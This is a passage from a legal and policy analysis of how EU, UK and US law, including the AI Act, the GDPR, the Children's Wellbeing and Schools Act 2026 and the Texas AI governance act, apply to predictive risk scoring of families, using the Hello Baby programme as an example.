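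The EU AI Act exempts some of the systems listed in Annex III from its high-risk rules. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) gives the example of a program that only compiles employees' attendance records for their managers and makes no judgement about anyone. A family's risk score is a judgement, and the Act doesn't allow this exemption for systems that profile people.

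The high-risk rules were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 through amendments that took effect in July, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). One reason was that the technical standards were late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a regularly updated timeline, shows that the first came out only in October 2026. Some systems have until August 2030. A European council could therefore start scoring families today without meeting any of these conditions, though the social-scoring ban and the GDPR would still apply.

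#### Automated decisions

The GDPR restricts decisions that a computer makes alone if they have legal effects or affect someone to a similar degree. In a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be such a decision if another organisation relies heavily on it. Hello Baby's score comes close to meeting that test because it determines most of the list of families that outreach workers call.

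Investigating families and offering them help differ most in how much they affect a family. An investigation would almost certainly be serious enough for the restriction to apply. Missing out on a phone call about a playgroup probably would not be, but missing out on three years of a social worker's help might be.

In a later case about the credit company Dun & Bradstreet, the court held that people are entitled to meaningful information about how such a score is produced, including the procedures and principles used. Hello Baby's phone script mentions the model only if a parent keeps asking, so it would probably not meet this standard.

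### The United Kingdom

The UK government is making it easier for agencies in England to combine records about children. Section 4 of the *Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act 2026*, which became law in April, requires certain bodies to share information. These include councils, the police, health services, designated education and childcare agencies, and organisations that work for them. A body that holds information about a child, or about a parent that relates to the child, must share it with another of these bodies if it considers the information relevant to the child's safety or welfare and sharing it may help the other body do its work.

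Professionals who share information under the duty don't need the parent's agreement and don't breach confidentiality. The one general exception applies when sharing would harm the child more than withholding the information. A nurse might use it if telling the council about a mother's depression would drive her away from treatment, since that would hurt the baby too.

This duty applies equally to help and investigation. It covers both "safeguarding" and "promoting the welfare of the child", so the same rule applies whether a nurse notes that a family needs a cot or suspects abuse. The government describes the change to staff mainly as a way to help. *Better care for children*, part of its plan for digital services, tells them that better information will let them detect needs early and offer support sooner.

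The Act also lets ministers require agencies to put a single identifying number for each child in their records. The government is starting with a pilot (Davison and Sinclair, 2026, *The Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act*). A common number would remove the need to match records about the same person from different agencies, one of the hardest steps in building a family model.

The duty to use the number applies only where it would directly help somebody protect or support children, and not through "a trial, study, audit or any other indirect means". Agencies therefore wouldn't have to add it to records just so that analysts could train a model. It is unclear whether running a finished model on live records counts as direct help.

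Section 4 came into force in April only for specified purposes, and the official text gives no start date for the rest. It has no rule about prediction, so it neither authorises nor forbids councils to score families. Councils still have to follow data protection law, but Parliament loosened the limits on automated decisions in 2025.

In 2020 the government-funded centre What Works for Children's Social Care tested risk-scoring models with four English councils, and none reached the accuracy the centre had set in advance. This gives councils a reason to be careful, but it doesn't legally bar them from using such models.

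### The United States

The United States has no general data protection law like the GDPR. Federal privacy rules cover some of the records a family risk model might use, such as medical and school records, but they don't give parents a general right to refuse to be scored.

American law protects families better against what an agency does with a risk score than against the scoring itself. The Constitution protects parents' custody of their children, so an agency normally needs a court order to remove a child, and a parent can contest it. An offer of diapers takes nothing away, which leaves a parent with little to challenge. So by default, parents scored for help have fewer rights in practice than parents scored for investigation.

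Federal policy encourages predictive scoring both for screening hotline calls and for finding families to help. In November 2025 President Trump signed an executive order on foster care that told the Department of Health and Human Services to expand states' use of predictive analytics and AI. The purposes it listed were recruiting and keeping foster carers, matching them with children, and directing federal money to where it works best. None of these involves scoring newborns' families. The department's Administration for Children and Families has since gone further, by including hotline screening in its list of uses and funding pilots meant to find families who could use earlier support.

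Texas has the American rule that most resembles the EU's ban. Since January 2026, its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act has barred government bodies from using AI to give people a social score that leads to unfavourable treatment, if that treatment is disproportionate or happens in an unrelated setting. The wording is close to the EU's, but the Act covers only systems used with the intention of assigning such a score. A Texas county could argue that it intends only to find families who need a home visitor. It's also unclear whether Texas courts would accept the Commission's view that favouring some families can count as treating the others unfavourably.

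New York City instead requires its agencies to disclose their algorithmic tools every year. Outsiders know what the city's child protection model predicts partly because of that rule. Neither the Texas law nor the city's gives parents a way to opt out.

Hello Baby lets parents opt out, but only as a matter of county policy. DHS could shorten the two-week window or stop mailing the postcard, and a parent who objected would have no obvious law to cite.
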